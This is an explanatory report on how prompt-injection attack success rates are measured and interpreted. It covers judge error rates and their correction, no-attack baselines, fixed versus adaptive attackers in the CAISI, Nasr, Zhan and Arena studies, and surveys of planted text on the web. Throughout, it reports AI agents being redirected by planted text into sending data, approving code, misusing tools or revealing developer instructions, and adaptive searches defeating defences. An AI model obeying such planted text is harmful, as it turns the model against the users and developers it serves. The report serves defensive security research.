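Some checks are deliberately loose. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) counted any executable call to the target function as a successful attack on their own test, whatever its arguments, but used a strict rule for their main results on AgentDojo. Without the defence they were studying, attacks on Grok 4.3 succeeded 100% of the time on their own test and 32.3% of the time on AgentDojo. The two tests also differ in their tasks and in how the planted text reaches the model, so the scoring rule may not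 explain the whole gap.

In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges decided appeals. Contestants had good reason to appeal when a successful attack was recorded as a failure but none to report the opposite error, so appeals mostly corrected successes that had been missed.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it reports a success when the attack succeeded. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it reports a success when the attack failed.

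A run can enter the count in two ways. The attack may succeed and the judge recognise it, which has a probability of TPR × true rate. Or the attack may fail and the judge report a success anyway, which has a probability of FPR × (1 − true rate). These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two measured success rates may not be comparable even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both systems. In their example, attacks on each system have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second. Most of the judge's errors are therefore false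 successes on the first system and missed successes on the second.

Real judges also make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error on other models. The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer in that study. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

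False successes distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack on the email assistant works 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. In 10,000 runs, the judge finds 90 of the 100 real successes and labels 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The measured rate is therefore 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, which is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false. If the developer then fixed the flaw completely, the measured rate would fall only to 2%, a drop of less than a third.

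This judge gives the right verdict in about 98% of runs. *PISmith* (2026) reports the same level of agreement for a real judge, GPT-4o-mini, which matched the verdict of two human annotators in 196 of 200 cases. The annotators agreed with each other every time. That is accurate enough for attacks that often succeed. But if all four disagreements were false successes, the FPR would be at least 2%, and for an attack that works 1% of the time, false successes would outnumber real ones. Overall agreement is a poor measure of accuracy on rare events, because a judge that never reported a success would still be right about such an attack 99% of the time.

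### What correction can repair

If researchers know both error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the email assistant, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In practice the error rates are unknown, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with known correct verdicts, usually supplied by people.

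When successful attacks are rare, the sample used to estimate the judge's FPR has to be large. On 200 failed attacks, a judge with an FPR of 2% would make four errors on average, but could easily make two or six. Two errors would give an estimated FPR of 1% and a corrected success rate of 2.1%. Six would give an estimated FPR of 3% and a corrected rate below zero. It may take less work for people to read all 288 reported successes. That would remove the 198 false ones and leave a rate of 0.9%, which is slightly too low because the judge missed ten real successes.

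*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula divides by a number near zero. A judge that labels failed attacks as successes almost as often as it does successful ones provides little information about the true success rate. Researchers who reuse one calibration for several models also assume that the judge's error rates are the same on all of them.

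That assumption is false in the example with the 0.60 and 0.46 rates. Correcting each system's rate with its own error rates returns both to 0.50. If researchers apply the first system's error rates to both, the second system's corrected rate is about 0.27. The gap between two equally vulnerable systems then grows from 14 percentage points before correction to 23 after it.

An attacker can also change a judge's error rates. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack StruQ, it found a way to raise its score that was unrelated to the strength of the defence. A calibration set of ordinary outputs would not reveal how often a judge fails on text that a program has optimised to score well. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

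Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors doesn't change the rule for what counts as success. If the judge counts attempted emails, the corrected figure is a better estimate of attempted emails, but it doesn't measure how many invoices reached a stranger.

### What happens without an attack

Even a perfect judge will count some successes that the attack did not cause. For example, an assistant that reviews code will approve some of the changes an attacker wants even when there is no attack. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running the same tasks without the planted text, which gives a no-attack baseline.

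*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured a no-attack baseline for paper reviews, job applications, code reviews and email summaries. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes without an attack and 27% under the simplest attack. These equal rates are no evidence that the attack had any effect, though with 100 cases per task, the test could have missed a small effect. Without the baseline, the 27% approval rate under attack could be mistaken for a serious weakness.

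The strongest hand-written attack raised GPT-4o's approvals from a baseline of 27% to 89%. Without the attack, GPT-4o would have rejected 73 of every 100 changes. If the attack never turned an approval into a rejection, it got 62 of those 73 approved, or 85%. Averaged over all four tasks, the same attack reached 61% on GPT-5.6, compared with a baseline of 8%.

Baselines matter most when the attacker wants something the product might do anyway. A code reviewer, for example, often has good reasons to approve a change. Few email summaries would contain a stranger's link by accident, and GPT-4o never included the attacker's chosen link without an attack.

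Some program checks deal with part of this problem. Huang and colleagues required the attacker's goal to be unmet at the start of each run, which excludes changes that were already in place but not changes the agent would have made without any planted text. For tool calls, *On Task, Off Track* excludes actions that also occurred in the attack-free run, but a single attack-free run can miss behaviour that varies by chance. If an assistant approved each code change at random 27% of the time, and researchers excluded every change approved in one attack-free run, an attack with no effect would still appear to succeed on about 20% of all changes (0.73 × 0.27).

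The same difficulty affects tests that begin with unfavourable results. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) takes papers that a model scored below 8 in a clean review, adds planted text, and counts how many get a higher score, how many reach 8 and how many receive fewer criticisms. Starting with low-scoring papers prevents those that already had high scores from counting as successes. But if the model's scores vary from run to run, some papers will have scored low by chance and would score higher if reviewed again without the planted text. A second clean review of the same papers would show how many.

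## How the rate depends on the attacker

Even with a settled rule for success, a checked judge and a measured no-attack baseline, attacks on the same recipe assistant can succeed at different rates depending on the attacker. If the person who edited the page wrote one instruction about honey and never looked at it again, the assistant might add honey to 5 lists in 100. If she opened her own account with the assistant, tried 50 wordings and kept the best one, it might add honey to 60 in 100.

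A success rate therefore describes a system and an attacker together. If so, changing only the attacker should change the rate, and should sometimes change which of two systems looks safer. If the rates barely changed, or all rose by the same proportion, readers could ignore the attacker when comparing products.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and competitions

A fixed attack set is a collection of texts that researchers write before the test and use unchanged on every system. It takes little work to run, and anyone with the texts can repeat the test. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular system or defence. Software can revise an attack by producing variants, scoring them and building on the best. In competitions, people revise the attacks, usually for prize money.

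Adaptive tests differ in what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker can make and what each attempt reveals. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues gave their software complete access to the models and defences it attacked. In the main tests by Nasr and colleagues, the software learned from the agent's actions and, where there was a filter, from the filter's confidence score.

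| Test | What the attacker knows | Budget | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack in *AgentDojo* | Nothing learned from the system under test | One text per case | None |
| Zhan and colleagues | The prompts, the defence and the models' parameters | An automated search for each case | How each change affects the model's probabilities |
| Nasr and colleagues, software | The attacker's goal and the tool calls it needs | Up to 800 queries per case | The agent's output and any filter's score |
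| Nasr and colleagues, contest | The user's task and the attacker's, but not whether a defence is present | Each contestant's choice | A live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls |
| Arena, Dziemian and colleagues | The conversation so far and the exact harmful action | Each contestant's choice | The agent's response to each attempt |

### One agent, two rates

The cleanest comparison comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute. It describes tests of an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The team used AgentDojo, whose original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, a 2026 essay from the research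 group TAIRC.

CAISI's staff fixed errors in the test and added more serious attacker goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of a user's cloud files and sending personalised phishing emails. They released the adapted code as US AISI's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was significantly more robust than the previous version against attacks from earlier tests. A fixed test would have shown only this improvement. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to find attacks suited to the new model. The red team developed these attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on held-out office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks, which they had not been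 designed for.

The agent was the same in both measurements, so the difference comes from the attack. The team scored the new attacks on held-out tasks, so the attacks can't have succeeded merely by fitting the tasks used to develop them. AgentDojo normally counts a single attempt per case, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain the gap. However, CAISI doesn't report how many hours or trials the red team spent, so it's unclear how much effort the extra 70 percentage points took.

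CAISI also found that repeated attempts raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. If every case had been equally vulnerable, 25 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in practically all of them, so the cases where every attempt failed must have been much harder than average. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately because an average can hide a rare success that would do great damage.

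### Defences against a revised attack

Developers usually test a new defence on attacks that already exist. Zhan and colleagues instead designed attacks against each of eight defences. Some were filters, some changed the text the model received, and one trained the model further on examples of attacks it had resisted. The team used two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and 100 cases drawn from a public set of 1,054. Two defences did not suit the Llama agent, which left 14 combinations of defence and model.

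With no defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The extra training cut the Vicuna agent's rate to 12%. After the attacker adapted, the rate exceeded 50% in all 14 combinations of agent and defence, including all six with the Llama agent, which had looked safe even without a defence.

An intensive search might succeed even if it ignores the defence. Zhan and colleagues checked this for two defences by also running texts that software had optimised against the undefended agent. One defence paraphrases incoming text. On the Llama agent, texts optimised without regard to this defence succeeded 8% of the time, while texts optimised against it succeeded 54% of the time. The other defence blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the corresponding rates were 22% and 61%. So most of the attacker's success in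 these cases came from knowing about the defence.

This attacker had advantages that few real attackers have. It could read the model's parameters, and the defence's too when the defence was itself a model. The attacks also build on a search method that, in its usual setting, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, by the count of Nasr and colleagues, or 256,000 queries to produce one short text. The software also optimised each text on the same case used to score it. The 50% figure therefore shows that the defences can fail, but it doesn't estimate the chance that a stranger's web page would defeat them.

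The attacker was weak in one respect, because the software optimised the attack only for the agent's first action, while stealing data required two. Averaged over the defences, adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent succeeded 90% of the time when one harmful action was enough and 68% of the time when the agent had to find data and then send it. An attacker who planned for both steps might have done better. The team also tested each defence alone, although a real product may combine several.

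### Systems that look equally safe

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, ten of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo, the team ran an automated search on 80 cases and compared it with a fixed attack template that comes with the test:

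| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |

PIGuard is a filter. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Spotlighting marks parts of the input so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection.

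The last five systems have rates of 0% or 1% under the fixed attack and 47% to 99% under the automated search. MetaSecAlign and GPT-5 Mini, each with Spotlighting, differ by one percentage point under the fixed attack and by 52 points under the automated search. The rates did not rise by the same proportion, so no single correction factor could convert fixed-attack results into adaptive ones.

Part of each gap arises because success is counted differently in the two columns. The search succeeded if any of up to 800 queries worked, whereas the template was a single text. The median number of queries before the first success was 13 for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for undefended GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort required. This comparison shows what a persistent attacker can achieve, but CAISI's is better evidence for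 the effect of adaptation alone.

Knowledge of the defence helped the attacker here too, but less than in the experiments with small models. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about the defence, and in 95% with exact details of how MELON worked.

PIGuard resisted the search better than most of the other defences, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary user tasks with it, compared with 74% without any defence. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also stop some attacks by accident, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would remain even this robust if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

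### People against software

The same team compared its software with contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one contestant succeeded on each, while the software succeeded 69% of the time. Counting people collectively favours them, because hundreds of contestants each started from scratch and the software did so only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software.

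The success rate in a contest depends on who takes part. The organisers ran pairs of challenges with the same model and task, one with a defence and one without. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. With the reasoning version of the same model, the rate was 12.8% without Protect AI's filter and 32.5% with it. A filter that only blocks text is very unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the people attacking the defended versions were probably more skilled or had already learned what worked on the undefended ones. In these pairs, the differences between groups of attackers were large enough to hide any effect of the defence.

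### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing, ran the Arena with government institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or shopping functions in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. The published rates exclude four pilot scenarios.

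Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with the agent already working on a user's request. The contestant wrote one part of the material the agent was about to read, such as a comment in a file or a message in an inbox. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

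Every model had at least one attack succeed against it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks succeeded most often on agents with tools (4.82%), less often on agents operating a screen (3.13%) and least often on coding agents (2.51%). A model's developer seemed to matter more than its general ability. Models with higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models the correlation could easily be due to chance.

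The 50 most active contestants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, and everyone could choose what to attack. The organisers gave the models random pseudonyms for each contestant so that well-known models wouldn't attract extra attention. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the attack success rate against a model. Uneven attention is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 17-fold gap between the most and least robust models, although the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill.

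For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the success rate did not depend much on how long the contest lasted. The rate would have fallen if contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, and risen if they had all been learning quickly. Because it stayed roughly constant, it is fairer to compare models that faced different numbers of attempts.

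The contestants may not have kept finding new weaknesses at a steady pace, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a contestant could change a few words in a successful text and count it again. For three models the line steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective approach and others reused it. In the set the team later reran, 63 successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, used nearly identical texts from one person. Several models might have looked safer if that person hadn't entered.

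### Attacks carried from one model to another

The team reran the attacks that had succeeded against each model on the other models. Each group of attacks is in effect a separate fixed set, so the reruns also test whether the success rate depends on the system alone. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

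Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore have a success rate of 0% in a test built from the Qwen attacks, but more than 10% in one built from attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strength of a fixed attack set depends on how hard the attackers had to work to create it. Even thousands of attacks developed against a weak model reveal little about a strong one.

The reruns also limit the claim about pairings. The overall order of the models changed somewhat, but the Claude models remained the most robust, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT-5 models. If the rates reflected only the attackers, this order would not have held under a different selection of attacks. Although the percentages depend heavily on the attacker, large differences in rank are partly due to the models themselves.

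### Why the Arena's rates are not frequencies

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. An attacker who plants text in a web page normally lacks this information, and might first have to discover details such as the identifier of a particular email.

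Estimating the frequency of successful attacks also requires knowing how often agents read content from strangers and how much of that content contains an attack. No contest can measure either. Suppose an assistant reads a million pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an attack. If each of those 100 daily attempts has a 0.5% chance of success, one will succeed every two days on average. If only one page in a million contains an attack, the same success rate gives one successful attack every 200 days.

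Attackers could exceed the contest's success rates, although "upper bound" is a fair description of the contestants' information. The rates average over all contestants, including beginners, and over every failed draft. The selected attacks that the team reran succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, five times the model's rate in the contest. An expert who used only the best of them could do better. The contest also allowed only a single turn, which excluded attacks that build up over several exchanges.

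The tested systems differed from products in two ways that probably raised the rates. Developers who normally run filters alongside their models switched the filters off at the organisers' request. Most of the models also ran with reasoning disabled, so they could not write out intermediate steps before acting. The organisers disabled reasoning to be fair to models without a reasoning mode, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

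Reasoning may affect how often attacks succeed. In the reruns, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. This difference is modest and comes from one model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the contest with its reasoning on. For the other models, nobody knows how much the published rates would change in a product that leaves reasoning on. The team planned to test models in both modes in its next contest.

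It also hoped to publish updates every quarter. Gray Swan's *Latest News* has posts up to August 2026, but its most recent Arena results are from March. The latest figures therefore describe Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and other models of that generation, most of which now have successors.

### How much should a test attacker know?

Developers can reasonably object that adaptive tests assume attackers know more than they realistically would. Whoever edits the recipe page can't see the assistant's parameters, a filter's confidence score or the visitor's conversation. Zhan and colleagues' results support the objection, because attacks that weren't adapted to the rewriting defence on the Llama agent succeeded only 8% of the time. If a company can keep such a defence secret, this lower rate may be closer to what its users face.

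However, attackers can obtain much of this knowledge. Anyone can open an account with a public assistant, put text on their own web page and see how the assistant responds. Attackers can also develop attacks on an open model and reuse them on their target. In the Arena, attacks developed on a robust model often worked on other models. Attackers may not need to know the target's details either. CAISI's attacks for office tasks also worked on banking and travel tasks, and the search defeated MELON in three-quarters of cases without any information that MELON was in use.

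Security researchers also have a reason to assume a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a defence works, regardless of the resources needed to break it. They follow the cryptographic convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence isn't secure if it can be broken with a day's work on ordinary rented hardware. On this approach, a high success rate for adaptive attacks refutes a claim of robustness, while a low rate means only that these particular attackers failed.

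The alternative, a fixed test, soon becomes outdated because developers can train on published attacks and attackers stop using the ones that no longer work. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with predefined goals and unchanging attacks create a false sense of security. Zou works for Gray Swan, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government's results agree with it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (March 2026) describes contests as especially useful for models that already resist the known fixed attacks.

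A success rate measured with adaptive attacks is the better test of a developer's claim that a product is secure, because such a claim has to cover attackers who adapt. It is a worse guide to how many users will suffer an attack this year, since many real attackers are probably careless, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated ones. A fixed set of attacks is also better for checking whether an update has brought back an old flaw. A developer can serve all these purposes by publishing rates for both a fixed attack and an adaptive one, and stating the attacker's knowledge, budget and feedback for each.

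Some designs make the attacker almost irrelevant. In what Nasr and colleagues call plan-then-execute defences, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads anything a stranger could have written, so planted text can't add a payment to the plan. The team didn't test these defences because its attacks were certain to fail in most of the selected scenarios, however many queries the software made. Such an agent can handle fewer tasks, since it can't, for example, read an email to find out what to do next. Planted text may also still corrupt the information the agent uses within its plan, such as the contents of a summary, and the success rate of attacks with that aim again depends on who wrote the text.

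## From test environments to products in use

In a test, researchers put the planted text in front of the model, so an attack that succeeds 30% of the time there does not harm 30% of a product's users. A user might go months without the assistant reading a page that contains planted text. Even if the assistant reads such a page and obeys the text, a filter may block the action or the user may cancel it.

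### The chain from planted text to harm

Suppose the recipe assistant can also order groceries, and count a session as harmful if the user ends up paying for something a stranger chose. Five things have to happen. Hostile content must exist where the assistant looks (E), and the assistant must retrieve it (R). The content must redirect the model (M). The order must then pass the product's other safeguards, such as filters and spending limits (S), and the user must fail to stop it (U). The chance of harm per session is

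P(harm) = P(E) × P(R | E) × P(M | E, R) × P(S | E, R, M) × P(U | E, R, M, S)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the share of sessions that pass one stage among those that passed all the earlier ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Stage | Chance of passing it | Sessions left out of 1,000,000 | Value in a typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content exists where the assistant looks | 1% | 10,000 | 100% |
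| The assistant retrieves it | 20% | 2,000 | 100% |
| It redirects the model | 30% | 600 | Measured |
| The order passes the other safeguards | 25% | 150 | 100% if there are none |
| The user doesn't stop it | 40% | 60 | 100% if there is no user |

In this example, the attack success rate is 30%, but harm occurs in only 60 sessions per million, or 0.006%. Both figures are correct, though the first is 5,000 times the second. A benchmark that plants text in a file the agent has to read sets the first two factors to one. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did this, and also ran without the developers' filters or a user who could cancel an action. When Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat a local file to read, they also set retrieval to one.

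The laboratory rate isn't an upper limit on harm either. The rate of harm can't exceed the true value of any factor in the chain, but tests with weak or outdated attacks may greatly underestimate the third factor.

### Factors that move together

The formula is exact if each factor is conditional on the earlier stages. In practice, different teams measure different factors on different attacks, and multiplying their averages can give a badly wrong answer.

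Suppose 90% of the planted texts an assistant retrieves are crude and 10% are careful (again, the numbers are invented). Crude texts redirect the model 1% of the time, and 5% of the resulting actions get past the filter. For careful texts the figures are 50% and 80%. Overall, 4.0% of texts both redirect the model and get past the filter. Multiplying the average rates for all texts, 5.9% for redirecting the model and 12.5% for getting past the filter, gives only about 0.7%. That is less than a fifth of the true share, because the texts that redirect the model are mostly the ones that get past the filter.

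The later stages can also be linked. An order for one cheap jar of honey is more likely than a large order both to stay under a spending limit and to escape the user's notice. An attack can also do well at one stage for a reason that makes it fail at another. For example, an attack that takes over the whole answer may redirect the model reliably but be so conspicuous that most users stop it.

Safeguards also change over time. Google describes indirect injection in its Workspace office products as a problem without a one-time fix, and says it keeps changing its defences. The measured probability of bypassing these defences is therefore valid only for the period in which it was measured.

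### Ten commercial applications, then 36

The chain was much shorter in an early study of commercial products, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The study tested direct injections by an application's own user and excluded attacks through poisoned external content. A direct attacker supplies the hostile text, so the first two factors really are one, and no other user is there to intervene.

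The pilot study covered ten applications from a public directory, two in each of five categories, which included chatbots, programming assistants, writing assistants and business analysis. It tested three known kinds of attack with three goals and tried each combination five times. The attacks achieved the two simplest goals every time on both chatbots. On one programming assistant, one kind of attack achieved one goal in four of five attempts, and all other attempts in the pilot failed.

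Liu and colleagues did not find even these successes convincing, because chatbots are meant to answer simple questions and the programming assistant had only done its normal job of putting a requested phrase into a web page.

Attacks failed for reasons that testing the model alone would not have revealed. One application, which helps people weigh up decisions, rewrote every input before analysing it, and the rewriting removed the attack. Some applications displayed output only if it was in a set format. Others worked in several steps with a time limit on each, so a manipulated answer might never appear on the screen. These features act as safeguards, though the developers may not have built them with security in mind.

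The team then wrote a program called HouYi, which infers an application's purpose from its answers and revises the attack after each failure. They ran it on 36 applications, including the original ten, making five attempts at each of five goals. The goals included extracting the developer's instructions and making the application write spam. The reported success rate of 86.1% means that at least one attempt succeeded on 31 of the 36 applications.

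An application that gave way in two out of five attempts counts as much as one that always did. This matters little, because 27 of the 31 gave way on every attempt at every applicable goal. The success criterion is a bigger problem. The 31 include both chatbots from the pilot, and a general chatbot might carry out some of the goals, such as writing a short program, for anyone who asked. Without a baseline of plain requests, it is hard to tell how many of the 31 had a real flaw. Ten vendors, including Notion, a note-taking service with over 20 million users, confirmed the findings.

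The paper's estimate of financial loss also treats uncertain factors as certain. It estimates that the developers of Parea, a free service that improves users' prompts, faced a daily loss of $259.20 from people using its model for their own purposes. The calculation multiplies 90,000 tokens a minute by the model's price per token and by the 1,440 minutes in a day. This assumes that someone ran the service at that rate around the clock, and the paper reports no evidence that anyone did. The 86.1% figure is also historical, because it describes applications and models from 2023.

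### Chatbots on shop websites

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) measured more of the attack chain for indirect injection, in the chatbots that small businesses add to their websites. The study examined 17 plugins, ready-made components that connect a website to a commercial language model. It found the plugins' code on 10,417 sites in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474.

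A plugin's code on a page doesn't guarantee a working chatbot. Of 200 sites that the team checked by hand, 195 were online, 180 still had the code, 162 displayed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. Counting sites by their code would have overstated the number of working chatbots by 60%. Many of the broken chatbots had stopped answering because their paid credit with the model's provider had run out.

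The team tested direct injection on live sites. Eight of the plugins had a flaw that let visitors forge messages from someone else, in most cases even the developer. The team used the flaw on 300 randomly chosen sites with the most popular plugin to try to get the chatbots to reveal their developers' instructions. Because the team did not know the real instructions, it counted an attempt as successful when the answer contained at least three sentences that read like a developer's instructions. A plain request succeeded on 1% of the sites. Forged messages succeeded on 56% when they appeared to come from the developer and on 55% when they appeared to come from the chatbot itself. In total, the attempts succeeded on 219 sites (73%). The plugin's maker has since fixed the flaw.

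These tests affected only the researchers' own sessions, apart from leaving entries in the plugins' logs. Planting a hostile product review would have been different, because a chatbot could repeat it to every later customer. Kaya and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that ordinary reviews already reached the chatbots. They picked 100 online shops at random from those with a working chatbot built on the same popular plugin:

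| Condition | Shops |
|---|---|
| The shop has a working chatbot | 100 |
| Customers can submit reviews or comments | 41 |
| Product pages display them | 36 |
| The chatbot gave details found only in reviews | 13 |

According to the abstract, about 13% of e-commerce sites have exposed their chatbots to third-party content, but the sample covers only shops that use one particular plugin. With 100 shops, sampling error gives a range of roughly 8% to 21%. The true figure may well be higher, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions, some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers, and third-party content can also reach chatbots through guest posts and support threads.

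The 13% figure measures how often attackers could use this route. It doesn't measure whether any have, because the researchers looked for ordinary reviews rather than hostile ones.

The team tested how often planted text would redirect a chatbot by building a local replica of a plugin, filling it with 35 product pages from a maker of water bottles and running each configuration ten times. The outcome depended heavily on how the plugin labelled retrieved text. Seven of the 17 plugins present it to the model as part of the developer's instructions. With permissive instructions and no wrapping around the retrieved text, this made the attack succeed in an average of 38% of runs across five OpenAI models, compared with 8% when the replica labelled the text as the output of a tool. The results behind the 38% average ranged from none in ten for GPT-4o to nine in ten for GPT-4.1-mini.

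Multiplying 13% by 38% to estimate that about 5% of these shops are vulnerable would be reasonable only if their chatbots used the same mix of models as the replica and equally permissive instructions, and if a customer's question brought up the planted review. The team could not reliably determine which models the live chatbots used, and it found permissive instructions of this kind in only 36% of the cases where it had obtained the chatbot's instructions. Even a correct figure would measure the share of shops that are vulnerable, not the share of customers harmed.

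Stricter developer instructions helped against some goals but not others. In the replica's direct-injection tests, the team compared permissive instructions, stricter ones and ones that specifically banned writing code. Forged messages in the chatbot's name made the models write code in 59%, 38% and 15% of runs respectively. But when the goal was to misuse a tool that notifies staff, the rates were 48%, 67% and 71%. A shop owner who tested only the coding attack would conclude that the stricter instructions had made the chatbot safer.

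### How much planted text the web contains

Estimating the first factor in the chain requires searching the web itself. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, some 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers, working partly by hand, then removed matches that only discussed injection, such as tutorials and news stories, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

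About one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 therefore contained an injection. The paper's abstract gives a larger total, 15,387 injections on about 11,700 pages, because it includes results from searching directly for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The extra cases help show what injections look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because there is no matching count of pages without injections.

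Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. The search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. The archive also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a hostile site could show its injection to AI agents but not to the archive's crawler.

Few of the injections resemble the attacks in benchmarks. The team sorted all 15,387 by purpose, and some had more than one:

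| Aim of the planted text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether the reader is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
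| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The cases relevant to theft are the 13 in the last row, or about one in 1,200. Nine of these were attempts to get only a system's hidden instructions. Another 157 injections, which the table includes under disruption, were attempts to get the reader to run harmful commands. Many of the rest are attempts by publishers to keep automated collectors away from their material. If one of these works, it may harm a company gathering data rather than someone using an assistant.

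Site operators planted 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl results. Comments and similar contributions from visitors accounted for 1.8%, or 220 injections on 127 pages. One operator can put the same text on thousands of pages, so the number of pages is a poor guide to the number of people planting text. Across the whole collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

An injection on a page may also never reach the model. About half of all the injections were in response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. An assistant that works from the visible text never passes these headers to its model, so its retrieval factor for those injections is zero.

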